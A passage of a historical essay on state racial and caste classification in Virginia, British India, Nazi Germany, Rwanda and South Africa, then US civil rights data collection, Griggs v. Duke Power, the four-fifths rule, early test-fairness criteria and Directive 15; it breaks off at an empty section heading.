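Plecker was especially suspicious of Indians. He believed that every Indian family in Virginia had some Black ancestry and was using Indian identity as a step towards being classified as white. He based this largely on nineteenth-century birth and tax records, in which officials had often entered Indians as "colored" because the forms had few other categories. He refused to issue birth certificates that described people as Indian, or wrote on the back that they were "colored", and he pressed schools, hospitals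 and cemeteries to treat them as "colored" too. In 1943 he sent local officials a list of surnames by county, so that an Indian family's name was enough to have them classified as Black.

The legislature partly supported Plecker. In 1930 it defined anyone with ascertainable Black ancestry as "colored", but made an exception for Indians on the state's two reservations who had at least a quarter Indian and less than one-sixteenth Black ancestry. They counted as Indian only while they lived there, so moving could change a person's legal race. Plecker went further, and Virginia Places' *Impact of The 1924 Racial Integrity Act on Virginia's Native Americans* cites his 1943 assertion that Virginia Indians no longer existed.

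Walter Plecker's records continued to harm Virginia's tribes long after he retired. Federal rules adopted in 1978 require a group seeking recognition as a tribe to document its continuous existence, but for several decades Virginia's official records had listed members of these groups as Black. Virginia recognized six more tribes between 1983 and 1989, and in 1997 it allowed people to correct their birth certificates for free. The Pamunkey, who had kept their reservation since the seventeenth century, won federal recognition through the ordinary procedure in 2015. Six other tribes, including the Monacan and the Rappahannock, had to ask Congress, which recognized them by statute in January 2018.

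### Loving v. Virginia

In June 1958 Richard Loving, a white bricklayer from Caroline County, married Mildred Jeter in Washington, D.C. She had Black and Native ancestry, and the licence application listed her race as Indian, but she was "colored" under Virginia's 1930 definition. Police arrested the couple at home, and the Lovings pleaded guilty. A judge sentenced them to a year in prison but suspended the sentence on condition that they leave Virginia and not return together for 25 years.

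Virginia argued in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) that its law treated the races equally because it punished the white spouse and the Black spouse alike. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. Chief Justice Earl Warren noted that Virginia banned interracial marriage only when one spouse was white. He concluded that the classifications were "measures designed to maintain White Supremacy" and had no legitimate purpose. He traced the penalties to slavery and the 1924 law to the nativism that followed the First World War. The ruling ended marriage bans in Virginia and 15 other states.

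*Loving* concerned only marriage, and Virginia's sterilization law remained in place until the legislature repealed it in 1974. Wikipedia's *Racial Integrity Act of 1924* incorrectly says that the Court also overturned the sterilization law. The Court did not forbid governments to record race either. Warren objected to restricting the freedom to marry on racial grounds, and Virginia could still ask for race on its forms.

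## Imposed classification in India, Germany, Rwanda and South Africa, 1871 to 1994

British officials in India ranked castes, and the Nazi government in Germany classified people by how many Jewish grandparents they had. Belgian administrators in Rwanda recorded people as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa in identity booklets, and South Africa's apartheid government assigned every resident a race. Census officials in India mostly published totals for groups, but officials in the other three countries could look up how a particular person was classified, which made it much easier to act against that person.

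### India: castes in order of rank

A caste, or *jati*, is a hereditary group whose members usually marry within it and often share a traditional occupation. Hindu texts describe four broad ranks, from Brahman priests down to Shudra labourers, but India has thousands of castes, and many had no agreed place among them. A caste's standing could also differ between districts. British officials nevertheless tabulated people by caste from the first India-wide census, in 1871–72, and kept changing how they arranged the castes. In 1891 they grouped them by occupation. According to The Daily Star (2025), the ethnographer Herbert Risley, who ran the 1901 census, decided to rank them by "social precedence" instead.

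According to ThePrint, the main question in Risley's test was whether Brahmans accepted water from members of a caste and were willing to serve that caste. Risley mostly took the answers from high-caste officials, usually Brahmans, so the ranking reflected the views of high castes. It also left out distinctions among Brahmans that Risley knew about. In Bengal, for example, some Brahmans served low castes as priests, and other Brahmans refused water from these priests.

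He believed that caste rank came from race, and he had been measuring noses since the 1880s to prove it. The nasal index is

nasal index = 100 × (breadth of the nose / height of the nose)

so a nose 50 mm high and 35 mm wide scores 70. Risley claimed that if he listed castes by their average index, narrowest noses first, he got the order of social precedence. He then cited the match in support of the 1901 ranking. These were the measurements that Mahalanobis later found to be full of copying errors. In 1932 the sociologist G. S. Ghurye reworked the figures and found that noses and rank went together around the United Provinces but not in most other regions, which is hard to explain if race had produced caste rank everywhere.

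Some castes objected to the ranking immediately. The Khatris, a trading caste in the north, held a protest conference when officials proposed to class them as merchants instead of warriors, and Risley gave way. In Bengal the Chasi Kaibarttas, who were farmers, campaigned for the more respectable name Mahishya. L. S. S. O'Malley, who ran the 1911 census there, received hundreds of petitions from castes that wanted new names or higher places, and reported that they weighed one and a half maunds, or about 55 kilograms. He complained that people thought the census existed to fix the status of castes. This was a reasonable belief after 1901, though Risley's successors did not repeat the ranking. The petitions are an example of Hacking's looping effect, because the people being classified organized to change their classification.

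Historians disagree about how far the census created the caste system it described. Bernard Cohn and Nicholas Dirks argued that colonial officials made loose, local identities into fixed ones. Sumit Guha replied that Indian rulers had counted households by caste long before the British did, as the kingdom of Marwar did in the seventeenth century. Both can be right, because the British census made castes from distant provinces compete for places in one table, which local tax lists had not done.

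The published tables contained no names, and a low rank in them had no automatic legal effect. Some colonial laws, however, restricted people according to their group label. The Criminal Tribes Act of 1871 let officials register every member of a listed community and restrict their movements, and a Punjab law of 1900 stopped members of listed "agricultural tribes" from selling land freely to outsiders.

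From 1951, independent India's census recorded only the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the groups entitled to reserved seats and jobs. The last census to publish a full caste count, in 1931, listed 4,147 castes. The Mandal Commission, which recommended reserving 27% of central government jobs for "Other Backward Classes", therefore had to estimate their share of the population, 52%, from figures that were half a century old. A separate survey in 2011 let people state their caste freely and collected about 4.6 million different names, including surnames, clan names and spelling variants. The government never published the caste results.

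In April 2025 the Indian government announced that the next census would count caste again, with a reference date of 1 March 2027 for most of the country. Supporters want current numbers for setting quotas. Opponents fear that the count will strengthen caste loyalties and prompt new claims. The petitions of 1911 suggest that such claims will come, but the count may still be worth having because existing quotas rest on poor data. The choice between a fixed list and free answers will also matter, since a fixed list forces people into categories chosen by others, and free answers produced millions of caste names in 2011.

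### Germany: grandparents and the 1939 census

The Nuremberg Laws of September 1935 deprived Jews of citizenship and banned marriages between Jews and people "of German blood". A decree in November defined a Jew as anyone with at least three Jewish grandparents, or anyone with two who belonged to a Jewish congregation, was married to a Jew, or met one of two further conditions about birth. It classified other people with one or two Jewish grandparents as *Mischlinge*, or "mixed-breeds".

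The definition depended on which grandparents were Jewish. No physical test could determine this, so the decree used religion instead and counted any grandparent who had belonged to a Jewish religious community as fully Jewish. A Protestant woman who had converted to Judaism could therefore count as Jewish "by race" when her grandchildren were classified. In practice, people proved their ancestry with baptismal certificates and marriage records.

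In the German census of 17 May 1939, every household reported its members' ancestry and higher education on a supplementary card, which the Federal Archives historian Zimmermann describes in *Die Ergänzungskarten für Angaben über Abstammung und Vorbildung der Volkszählung*. The 1933 census had asked about religion rather than descent, so it did not record a Christian with Jewish grandparents as a Jew. The government threatened heavy penalties for false answers on the 1939 card and promised to use the answers only for statistics. Households could return the card in a sealed envelope.

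| Jewish grandparents | Nazi label | Official count, 1939 | People named on surviving cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or four | "Full Jew" | 233,646 | 203,765 |
| Two | "Mischling of the first degree" | 52,005 | 45,982 |
| One | "Mischling of the second degree" | 32,669 | 27,784 |

The census sorted people only by how many Jewish grandparents they had, a simpler test than the law's. Under the decree, some of the 52,005 people with two Jewish grandparents were legally Jews. This legal status mattered because the government deported most people whom it defined as Jews and had not already driven abroad, while most *Mischlinge* escaped deportation.

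Statistical offices processed censuses with punched cards. An operator read each form and punched a hole for each answer in a set position on a card. According to Edwin Black's *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), IBM's German subsidiary Dehomag recorded religion in column 22 when it processed the Prussian census returns of 1933, and hole 3 meant Jewish. A sorting machine could drop all the cards with that hole into one bin, and a tabulator could count them by district or occupation.

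Black argues that this speed made the machines central to finding and persecuting Jews. Critics reply that a tabulator produces totals, while the police needed names and addresses. The names were on the supplementary cards. After the statisticians finished, the cards for households with a Jewish grandparent went to the police registration offices in April and May 1941, despite the promise that they would be used only for statistics. They reached the Reich Genealogy Office, which certified people's ancestry, during 1942.

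Zimmermann reports that nobody has been able to prove that officials used the cards to prepare deportations, and he thinks it rather unlikely because the cards arrived so late. That argument is weaker for the police than for the Genealogy Office, because the police had the cards five months before mass deportations from Germany began in October 1941. A better reason for doubt is that the police did not need them. Germans had to register their addresses with the police, and from 1938 Jews had to carry identity cards marked with a J. From 1939 anyone the law defined as a Jew also had to join a national association, and the Gestapo used its card files. The census may still have exposed people missing from those lists, especially Christians of Jewish descent.

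The surviving cards cover about 130,000 households. The Genealogy Office had kept them in a building that the state had seized from Berlin's Jewish community. According to the Bundesarchiv, the cards have greatly improved the national memorial book of murdered Jews, because they give the last freely chosen address of many victims.

### Rwanda: how Hutu and Tutsi were told apart

Hutu, Tutsi and Twa shared a language and a religion, and many belonged to the same clans. Before colonial rule, "Tutsi" tended to mean people with cattle or a connection to the royal court, "Hutu" meant farmers and subjects, and the Twa were a small minority of hunters and potters. Children inherited the label from their fathers, but a family that gained or lost wealth could change labels over time. Europeans treated these labels as races and believed the Tutsi were a superior people who had migrated from the north.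 Belgium, which ruled Rwanda after the First World War, reserved most chiefs' posts and places in elite schools for Tutsi.

The archives do not support either version of the well-known account that the Belgians then assigned everyone a label by counting cows. *Imperialism and Racial Divisions*, a Lumen Learning textbook chapter, says that anyone with ten or more cattle counted as Tutsi. *A historical timeline of Belgium's divisive politics in Rwanda*, from Rwanda's The New Times, adds that officials measured people's noses. Vervust (2012), in *The Relative Importance of Ethnicity, Class and Race in Colonial Rwanda*, found surveys of individual hills from the late 1920s that list Tutsi with three or five cattle and Hutu with ten, eighteen and forty. Officials did use a ten-cow rule until 1926, but its purpose was to decide which Tutsi were rich enough to pay the higher tax rate, and in one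 district the threshold was five.

Census labels in Rwanda usually came from people's own statements, which local chiefs could reject. An administrator complained in 1953 that rich Hutu were declaring themselves Tutsi. In the district of Nyanza, the Tutsi share fell by almost two percentage points in a year, to 10.5%, because nobles had demoted several families "of dubious origins" to Hutu. In 1957 King Mutara Rudahigwa wrote that the entry depended only on what a person declared and often had no real basis. He wanted the labels abolished, which gave him a reason to say this, but the administrators' reports support his account.

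Vervust's evidence about the cows is strong, but it does not rule out a Belgian role in fixing these identities. Previously, a man could be Tutsi to his neighbours and Hutu to a chief. The form allowed only one answer, and Belgian policy had made "Tutsi" much more valuable than the others.

From 1930, officials in Rwanda recorded whether people were Hutu, Tutsi or Twa in identity booklets of 16 pages or more, which adult men also used to prove that they had paid their taxes. *Le papier conjure-t-il la menace ?* (Piton, 2019) traces the entry from these booklets to the identity cards of 1994. The first booklets had a line for "tribe", which became "race" in 1944. Rwanda introduced identity cards only after independence in 1962, and these put the entry under *ubwoko*, a Kinyarwanda word that had meant "clan" on the Belgian booklets. Piton found a birth register from the late 1970s in which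 a clerk had crossed out the old heading, "family", and written "ethnic group" above a column that now held Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. Combining registers from several decades by column would therefore mix clans with ethnic groups.

In the 1950s Rwandans argued openly about removing the labels. The king and his council, most of them Tutsi, asked the Belgians to remove them and suggested recording occupation instead. Nine Hutu intellectuals opposed this in the Bahutu Manifesto of March 1957. They wanted to end the Tutsi monopoly on office and education, and argued that without the labels nobody could establish the facts statistically. The labels stayed, partly because some Belgian officials also wanted them for surveys.

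Hutu parties took power between 1959 and 1962, and the new government used the labels to set quotas. In principle, each group got places in secondary schools and public jobs in proportion to its share of the population. This limited Tutsi to roughly a tenth of places, and officials seem to have understated the number of Tutsi to lower the limit further. The label appeared in the census file each commune kept on every resident, in its birth and marriage registers and residence permits, and in a school file that followed each pupil through the system.

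Many Tutsi therefore tried to get themselves registered as Hutu, by paying a local official or by moving to a commune where nobody knew the family. The government grew obsessed with forgery. When the Tutsi share fell from 11.05% to 10.94% in 1980, the interior ministry suspected false declarations. In 1987 a prefect received orders to seize the papers of all the descendants of a senior civil servant's grandfather and reissue them as Tutsi. Officials had registered the civil servant's family as Hutu around 1950 because it owned no large cattle.

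President Juvénal Habyarimana announced in November 1990, a month after Tutsi-led rebels invaded from Uganda, that new identity cards would leave out ethnicity. His government never issued them. On 6 April 1994 someone shot down his plane, and extremists in the army and government began to exterminate the Tutsi. Soldiers and militias set up roadblocks, often a few hundred metres apart, demanded cards and killed people whose cards identified them as Tutsi. At a church in Kigali, gendarmes compared the cards with a list of names before the militia went in. Human Rights Watch's *Leave None To Tell The Story* estimates that more than half a million people died, three quarters of Rwanda's Tutsi. Other estimates range from 800,000 to a million.

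False identity cards saved some people. One woman who had obtained a Hutu card in 1979 was taken to the edge of a pit four times and released each time she showed it. But the killers knew that cards could be false, and radio broadcasts constantly warned them about forgeries. They also went by appearance, genealogy and what neighbours knew. Piton retells the story of Claudette, a girl with a Hutu card whose neighbours grew suspicious. They sent a delegation to her father's home region, learned that her grandfather had once been known as Tutsi, and killed her father and grandfather. The cards made killing strangers much faster, but in the villages, where most Rwandans lived, neighbours could often identify victims without them.

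Officials also decided what individual cards said. At a trial in Paris in 2018, a survivor named Jovithe Ryaka testified that a clerk, a friend from his football team, had written "Hutu" on his replacement card to protect him. The mayor, Octavien Ngenzi, fined the clerk 500 francs and issued another card with "Tutsi" on it. The court upheld Ngenzi's life sentence for his part in the genocide.

### South Africa: appearance, acceptance and appeal

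South Africa made race the basis of its population records soon after the National Party won the 1948 election on a programme of apartheid, or racial separation. The law, Union of South Africa's *Population Registration* (1950), required the Director of Census to classify every resident as white, Coloured or native. He took the details from the 1951 census forms, so people's census answers became the basis for their legal race. He then gave each person an identity number, and everyone over 16 got an identity card that showed their race or ethnic group.

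A white person was someone who "in appearance obviously is" white or who was generally accepted as white. The definition excluded people who looked white but were generally accepted as Coloured. A native was anyone who belonged to an African tribe or race, or who was generally accepted as belonging to one. Everyone else was Coloured, including Indians and Chinese until the government divided the category in 1959.

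When appearance and acceptance conflicted, acceptance decided the matter in 1950. Parliament changed this in 1962 to make it harder to become white.

| Appearance | Generally accepted as | Under the 1950 Act | After the 1962 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously white | White | White | White |
| Obviously white | Coloured | Coloured | Coloured |
| Obviously not white | White | White | Coloured |
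| Obviously not white | Coloured | Coloured | Coloured |

A 1967 amendment made descent the main test. *Race and Colour* (1972), published in the New Zealand student newspaper *Salient*, explained that a person who looked white and whom everyone accepted as white could not be classified as white if one natural parent was Coloured. The change made decisions more consistent, but a mistake in a mother's record now passed to her children.

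The Act did not explain how to judge appearance, so officials improvised. Third Bit's *The Construction of Race* lists the methods that people remember: listening to accents, examining fingernails, interviewing neighbours, and the pencil test, in which an examiner pushed a pencil into a person's hair and took it as a sign of Coloured ancestry if the pencil stayed. The pencil test has no basis in the Act, and it is hard to say how often officials used it. The test measures how tightly hair curls. Hair curl and skin colour both vary between siblings, and officials put some siblings in different categories.

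The label determined where people could live, whom they could marry, which schools their children attended and what work they could do. A Coloured woman could not legally live in a white area with a sister whom officials had classified as white.

Anyone could object to their own or another person's classification. Objecting to another person's required a deposit of ten pounds, which the state kept if the objection failed, but contesting one's own required no deposit. A board of at least three people, chaired by a judge or magistrate, heard the case, and the person whose classification was in dispute could appeal to the Supreme Court. At first there was no time limit, but from 1956 people had only 30 days to contest their own classification. The government opened lists of names, addresses and races to the public at magistrates' offices, which helped neighbours, business rivals and estranged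 relatives make accusations.

South African government figures for 1985 show more than 1,000 reclassifications. The state moved 702 people from Coloured to white, 19 from white to Coloured and 249 from Black to Coloured. Nobody moved between Black and white. Most changes were to a category with more rights, as one would expect if people were seeking a better life rather than correcting clerical errors.

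Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star devoted a chapter of *Sorting Things Out* (1999) to race classification under apartheid. They distinguish classifying by a definition with fixed conditions, such as having two white parents, from classifying by comparison with a typical example, as people do when they say that someone "looks white". Apartheid officials switched between the two while treating race as a fact that a competent official could discover. Bowker and Star use the term "torque" for the way a person's life is twisted when their history conflicts with their official category.

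Sandra Laing was born in 1955 to white South African parents who belonged to the National Party, but she had darker skin and tightly curled hair. In 1966 police removed her from her white boarding school, and the government reclassified her as Coloured. Her father fought the decision in court and lost. A 1967 amendment to the law made her white again because both her parents were, though white families still shunned her. She later ran away with a Black man and had children with him. As a white woman she could not legally live with her family, so she applied to be reclassified as Coloured. Each classification followed the rules in force, but none fitted the life she was living. A better test of ancestry would not have helped, since nobody had seriously disproved her parentage. The harm came from making her schooling and her right to live with her family depend on her classification.

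Parliament repealed the Act in 1991, and the first election open to adults of every race followed in 1994.

### Records, compulsion and linked registers

These systems were easier to abuse because they kept a record for each person, assigned labels that people could not refuse, and linked registers so that a label in one carried over to another.

| State | Record of a named person's label | Could people refuse a label? | Where else the label went |
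|---|---|---|---|
| India | None in the published census | Rarely, but they chose the name they gave | Mostly group totals |
| Germany | 1939 ancestry card, and identity cards marked J | No | Police and Genealogy Office |
| Rwanda | Booklet, later a card | No, but some had it altered | Commune registers and school files |
| South Africa | Population register and identity card | No, but they could appeal | Public lists, copied from the census and the register |

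Individual records matter most because police and militias act against individuals. Risley's ranking was as crude as anything in the South African law, and his nasal index was worse than the pencil test, but the police could not use the 1901 tables to find a particular low-caste man. Links between records matter because they allow information given for a limited purpose to be used for others. Germans filled in the 1939 card under a promise of secrecy, and South Africans answered the 1951 census before they knew what the Director would decide. The European Union's AI Act now forbids systems that infer race from biometric data, which would cover a computerized nasal index but not a racial label on a form.

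None of these features is necessary for mass killing. Burundi had the same Belgian booklets as Rwanda, but its government left ethnicity off identity papers after independence. In 1972 its Tutsi-led army still killed perhaps 100,000 to 200,000 Hutu within a few months, starting with the educated, whom local officials and classmates could identify. Ramapo College, in its teaching material on the Rwandan card, sensibly holds that such cards make genocide easier but do not automatically lead to it.

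The Bahutu Manifesto's argument also had some merit, because nobody could show that Tutsi held most of the offices without counting Tutsi. But that count did not require everyone to carry an ethnic label. The Belgians' 1956 demographic survey estimated from samples that the population was 16.6% Tutsi, 82.7% Hutu and 0.7% Twa, and a sample of officials or pupils could have measured the monopoly too. Quotas do require proof of each applicant's group. India handles this with caste certificates, which people apply for when they want a reserved place, so those who never seek a reserved place need not carry proof of caste.

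## Categories for civil rights enforcement, 1945 to 1997

Officials in Virginia and South Africa recorded race so that the state could discriminate, but from the 1960s US agencies collected racial data to detect discrimination by employers, schools and lenders. According to National Academies researchers, officials needed clear definitions of each minority once American laws stopped excluding nonwhite people and began to protect them as minorities.

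Many civil rights campaigners at first wanted governments to collect less data on race. The American Civil Liberties Union asked the Census Bureau to drop the race question from the 1960 census, and New Jersey left race off its birth and death certificates in 1962 and 1963. Clarence Mitchell, the NAACP's chief lobbyist, warned that putting race on a form could lead to discrimination, a reasonable fear given how states had used such forms.

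By 1954, lawyers had found that they needed counts by group to prove discrimination. In *Hernandez v. Texas* (1954), Pete Hernandez appealed his murder conviction because Jackson County kept Mexican Americans off its juries. The census had counted Mexican Americans as white since 1940, so his lawyers had to infer the group from surnames. They showed that people with Mexican or Latin American surnames made up 14% of the county's population, and that none had served on a jury there in 25 years. Texas replied that Mexican Americans were white, and that white people sat on every jury. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction.

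### From census takers to households

The Census Bureau adopted self-identification mainly to save money and improve accuracy, reasons that had little to do with race. Tests after the 1950 census had shown that individual census takers influenced the answers they recorded. In 1960 the Bureau mailed forms ahead and sent census takers to collect them and fill in any blanks. In 1970 about 60% of households received and returned their forms by mail. Census takers who visited the rest could still record race by looking, and did not have to ask until 1980.

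The census count of American Indians rose from 343,410 in 1950 to 523,591 in 1960 and 792,730 in 1970. Births cannot explain growth of about 50% in each decade. Many people whom census takers would have recorded as white evidently described themselves as Indian, and some people probably became more willing to do so as the stigma faded.

### Workforce reports and *Griggs*

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination in programmes that received federal money (Title VI) and in employment (Title VII). Title VII eventually applied to employers with 25 or more workers, a threshold that Congress lowered to 15 in 1972. Title VII also created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which could require employers to keep records.

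Since 1966, employers with at least 100 workers, and many smaller federal contractors, have filed an annual report called the EEO-1. They fill in a grid with the number of workers in each job group by sex and race. The first version had nine job groups, from managers to labourers, and required counts of "Negro", "Oriental", "American Indian" and "Spanish American" workers. Proposals made in 2026 would end the reporting requirement.

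The EEOC told employers that they could count workers by race by looking around the workplace, and discouraged them from asking workers directly. So just as the census was moving to self-identified race, the main enforcement form relied on ascribed race. This made some sense, because an employer who discriminates acts on the race he sees. The form could show that Black people held 30% of a factory's labouring jobs and 1% of its skilled ones. Because it didn't record who had applied or who was qualified, it identified employers worth investigating but proved little by itself.

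*Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) made group comparisons much more important. Before Title VII took effect in July 1965, Duke Power's plant at Draper, North Carolina, had employed Black workers only in its labour department, whose highest-paying jobs paid less than the lowest-paying jobs in the other departments. The company already required a high school diploma for those other departments, and on the day Title VII took effect it added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work in them.

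The Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power by eight votes to none, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white people and 6% of Black people passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. White employees without diplomas had continued to do their jobs satisfactorily. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Act covered practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer could show business necessity. This became the legal theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory because it falls harder on one group.

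In *Griggs*, the Court did not say how large a difference in selection rates had to be to count as adverse impact. A panel that California's fair employment commission convened in 1971 settled on a threshold of 80%, after some members favoured 70% and others 90%. Four federal agencies adopted the figure in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under this four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. In *Griggs*, the ratio was 12/34, or 0.35, for the diploma requirement and 6/58, or 0.10, for the tests.

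The Guidelines treat the four-fifths rule as a rough guide. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. The ratio can also be misleading when selection rates are very high or very low. If 99% of white applicants and 82% of Black applicants pass a test, the ratio is 0.83, which is above the 0.8 threshold, although Black applicants fail 18 times as often. If an employer hires 2% of one group and 1.5% of another, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the threshold, although the rates differ by only half a percentage point.

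### Fairness criteria for tests, 1966 to 1976

*Griggs* concerned the results of a test, but psychologists were already arguing about when a test itself is biased. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this debate and compares it with fairness research in machine learning. It describes an early case in which Motorola did not hire Leon Myart, a Black applicant, after he took a five-minute screening test. An Illinois examiner found in 1964 that the company had discriminated, partly because the test took no account of deprived backgrounds. The state supreme court later decided the case without ruling on whether the test was fair.

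T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, gave the first formal definition in 1966. She called a test biased against a group if a prediction line fitted to everyone was consistently too high or too low for that group's members. In the notation of the fairness measures, where R is the score, Y the outcome and A the group, her condition is

E(Y | R = r, A = a) = E(Y | R = r)

for every score r and group a, where E means the average. People with the same score should do equally well on average, whatever their race. Cleary applied this to the SAT, the college admissions test that Brigham had adapted from the Army Alpha, and college grades at three state-supported institutions. She found little sign of bias. Later and larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get.

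Her race data came from an admissions office, an NAACP list of Black students, and class pictures. Some of the A values in the first formal study of test bias were therefore one researcher's judgement of a student's race from a photograph. Another psychologist, Robert Guion, wrote in the same year that there were no "clear yardsticks" for sorting people into racial categories.

Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness depends on how an employer or college uses a test. He thought each group should receive places in proportion to the number of its members who would succeed:

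P(D = 1 | A = a) / P(Y = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a

Here D = 1 means that a person gets a place, and Y = 1 means that they would succeed in it. Thorndike was willing to use a different cut-off for each group to achieve this.

Richard Darlington put the competing ideas into one formalism in the same year. Let ρ(A,R) be the correlation between group and score, ρ(A,Y) between group and outcome, and ρ(R,Y) between score and outcome. He listed four possible conditions:

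1. ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) / ρ(R,Y), which is Cleary's condition
2. ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y), which is Thorndike's
3. ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y), so that group has no link to score among people with the same outcome
4. ρ(A,R) = 0, so that group and score are unrelated

Suppose that group and outcome correlate at 0.2, and score and outcome at 0.5. For the test to be fair, group and score must correlate at 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 or 0, depending on the condition. For two groups of equal size, these correspond to gaps between average scores of about 0.87, 0.41, 0.20 and 0 standard deviations. Under Cleary's condition, a less accurate test may show a larger gap between groups and still count as fair. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's conditions can both hold only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups have the same average outcome.

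The conflict also arises in actual decisions. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black people apply for a job and take a test that gives only high and low scores. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 30% of low scorers would succeed in the job. If 60 White and 20 Black applicants score high, then 60 White and 40 Black applicants would succeed, counting both high and low scorers. The employer hires every high scorer and nobody else.

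| Criterion | Quantity that must be equal | Nearest measure today | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary (1966) | Success rate at each score | Calibration | 80% and 30% | 80% and 30% |
| Linn (1973) | Success rate among people hired | Predictive parity | 80% | 80% |
| Thorndike (1971) | People hired / people who would succeed | None | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Cole (1973) | Share of capable people hired | Equality of opportunity | 80% | 40% |
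| Petersen and Novick (1976) | Cole's share, and the share of incapable people rejected | Equal error rates | 80% and 70% | 40% and 93% |
| Darlington's fourth (1971) | Share of the group hired | Equal selection rates | 60% | 20% |

The test meets the first two criteria and fails the other four. Its selection-rate ratio is 0.33, so it also fails the four-fifths rule. These failures occur because 24 of the 40 capable Black applicants scored low, compared with 12 of the 60 capable White ones. To satisfy Thorndike, the employer could also hire 20 low-scoring Black applicants while rejecting 40 White applicants with the same score. On average, 22 of the 40 Black people hired would then succeed, or 55%, which violates Linn's condition.

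Hutchinson and Mitchell report that Nancy Cole's criterion is identical to equality of opportunity, which computer scientists introduced under that name in 2016. Computer scientists call the conditional-probability rule that Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick described in 1976 equalized odds. Darlington's correlations are equivalent to today's measures only when all the variables are normally distributed, which a race label with two values never is.

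Several of these researchers thought that no formula could settle the question. Darlington wanted decision-makers to state openly how much extra weight, k, they gave to selecting members of a disadvantaged group, then choose the test that best predicted the outcome with that weight included. Petersen and Novick also preferred to weigh benefits and harms directly. Research on formal criteria largely stopped after 1976, and Cole wrote in 2001 that it had produced no clear way to tell whether a test was fair.

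In 1981 the US Employment Service began holding groups to different standards by converting job applicants' test scores into percentiles within their own racial or ethnic group. Critics called this race-norming. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, along with different cut-off scores by race on employment tests, so a US employer cannot simply adopt a fairness method that sets a separate threshold for each racial group.

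### Directive 15

By the early 1970s, the agencies that enforced these laws used different lists of racial categories. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights complained in 1973 that federal agencies had too little racial data to tell whether their benefits reached minorities fairly, and relied on haphazard observation instead.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Standards for the Classification of Federal Data on Race and Ethnicity* (1994) traces common categories to a 1973 report on higher education for Chicanos, Puerto Ricans and American Indians. The report deplored the lack of usable data, and Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of health, education and welfare, took up its call for shared definitions. In June 1974 a federal committee on education set up a group of 25 officials from agencies that collected or used racial data. *The Roots of 'Hispanic'* (Fears, 2003) identifies the group's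 chairman as Charles Johnson of the Census Bureau and reports that few records of its work survive.

The group finished a draft in spring 1975. Four agencies, including the EEOC, agreed to try it for at least a year, and officials made small revisions in 1976. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal statistics, issued the categories for all agencies on 12 May 1977 as Directive 15.

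The Office of Management and Budget's *Race and Ethnic Standards for Federal Statistics and Administrative Reporting* (1977) listed four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and two ethnicities ("Hispanic origin" and "Not of Hispanic origin"). It described the categories as neither scientific nor anthropological and ruled out using them to decide eligibility for federal programmes.

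Most of the definitions were geographical. A White person was someone with origins in "the original peoples of Europe, North Africa, or the Middle East". The definition of Black was circular, since it covered people with origins in "the black racial groups of Africa". Ancestry was enough for every race except American Indian, which also required tribal affiliation or community recognition. South American Indians and Aboriginal Australians fit none of the categories.

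Hispanic became an ethnicity partly because earlier methods of counting the group had failed. According to the National Academies' *Multiple Origins, Uncertain Destinies* (2006), the Census Bureau had identified people of Mexican origin in five southwestern states by Spanish surname. Intermarriage and the immigration of Filipinos, many of whom have Spanish surnames, made this less reliable. In 1970 the Bureau asked a 5% sample about Spanish origin, separately from race. Hundreds of thousands of people in the central and southern United States apparently ticked "Central or South American" by mistake.

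In June 1976 Congress required statistics on people of Spanish origin, so the new list had to identify them. A separate question did this without making them a race. A racial category would have made the White and Black counts no longer comparable with earlier ones, which included Hispanic people, and would have revived the dispute over the Mexican category of 1930. Grace Flores-Hughes, a Mexican American member of the drafting group, told Fears that its members chose the word "Hispanic", contrary to the common belief that President Nixon did. The word first appeared on a census form in 1980.

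Middle Eastern people stayed in the White category, where the courts and the census had generally put them. A federal appeals court had allowed a Syrian immigrant to naturalize as white in 1915. The drafting group's surviving papers are too thin to show how much its members debated this. The draft also classed people from the Indian subcontinent as White. The Supreme Court had denied Indians that status in *Thind* in 1923, but by the 1970s it had become a disadvantage for some legal purposes. A small organization of Indian immigrants objected that the label would exclude Indians from minority programmes, and officials moved them to Asian or Pacific Islander. This suggests that lobbying mattered, and Arab Americans seem to have run no comparable campaign at the time.

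Most forms allowed only one answer. For people of mixed origins, Directive 15 directed agencies to use the category that "most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community". This resembles the "generally accepted" test in South Africa's 1950 law, though the directive gave the category no legal status.

Local officials and courts sometimes penalized people for racial claims they judged to be false. Philip and Paul Malone, twin brothers, applied to the Boston Fire Department as white in 1975 and were rejected. They applied again as Black in 1977, while the department was under a court order to hire more minorities, and got in with lower scores. The city dismissed them in 1988, and a Massachusetts judge upheld the decision. The test was whether they looked Black, had documents showing Black ancestry, or lived as Black people and had that reputation in their community. The brothers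 cited a photograph of a great-grandmother, which was not enough. Bernstein, a critic of the categories, argues in *The Modern American Law of Race* (2021) that racial identity in the United States is less a matter of self-identification than most Americans believe.

### Federal surveys, schools and employers

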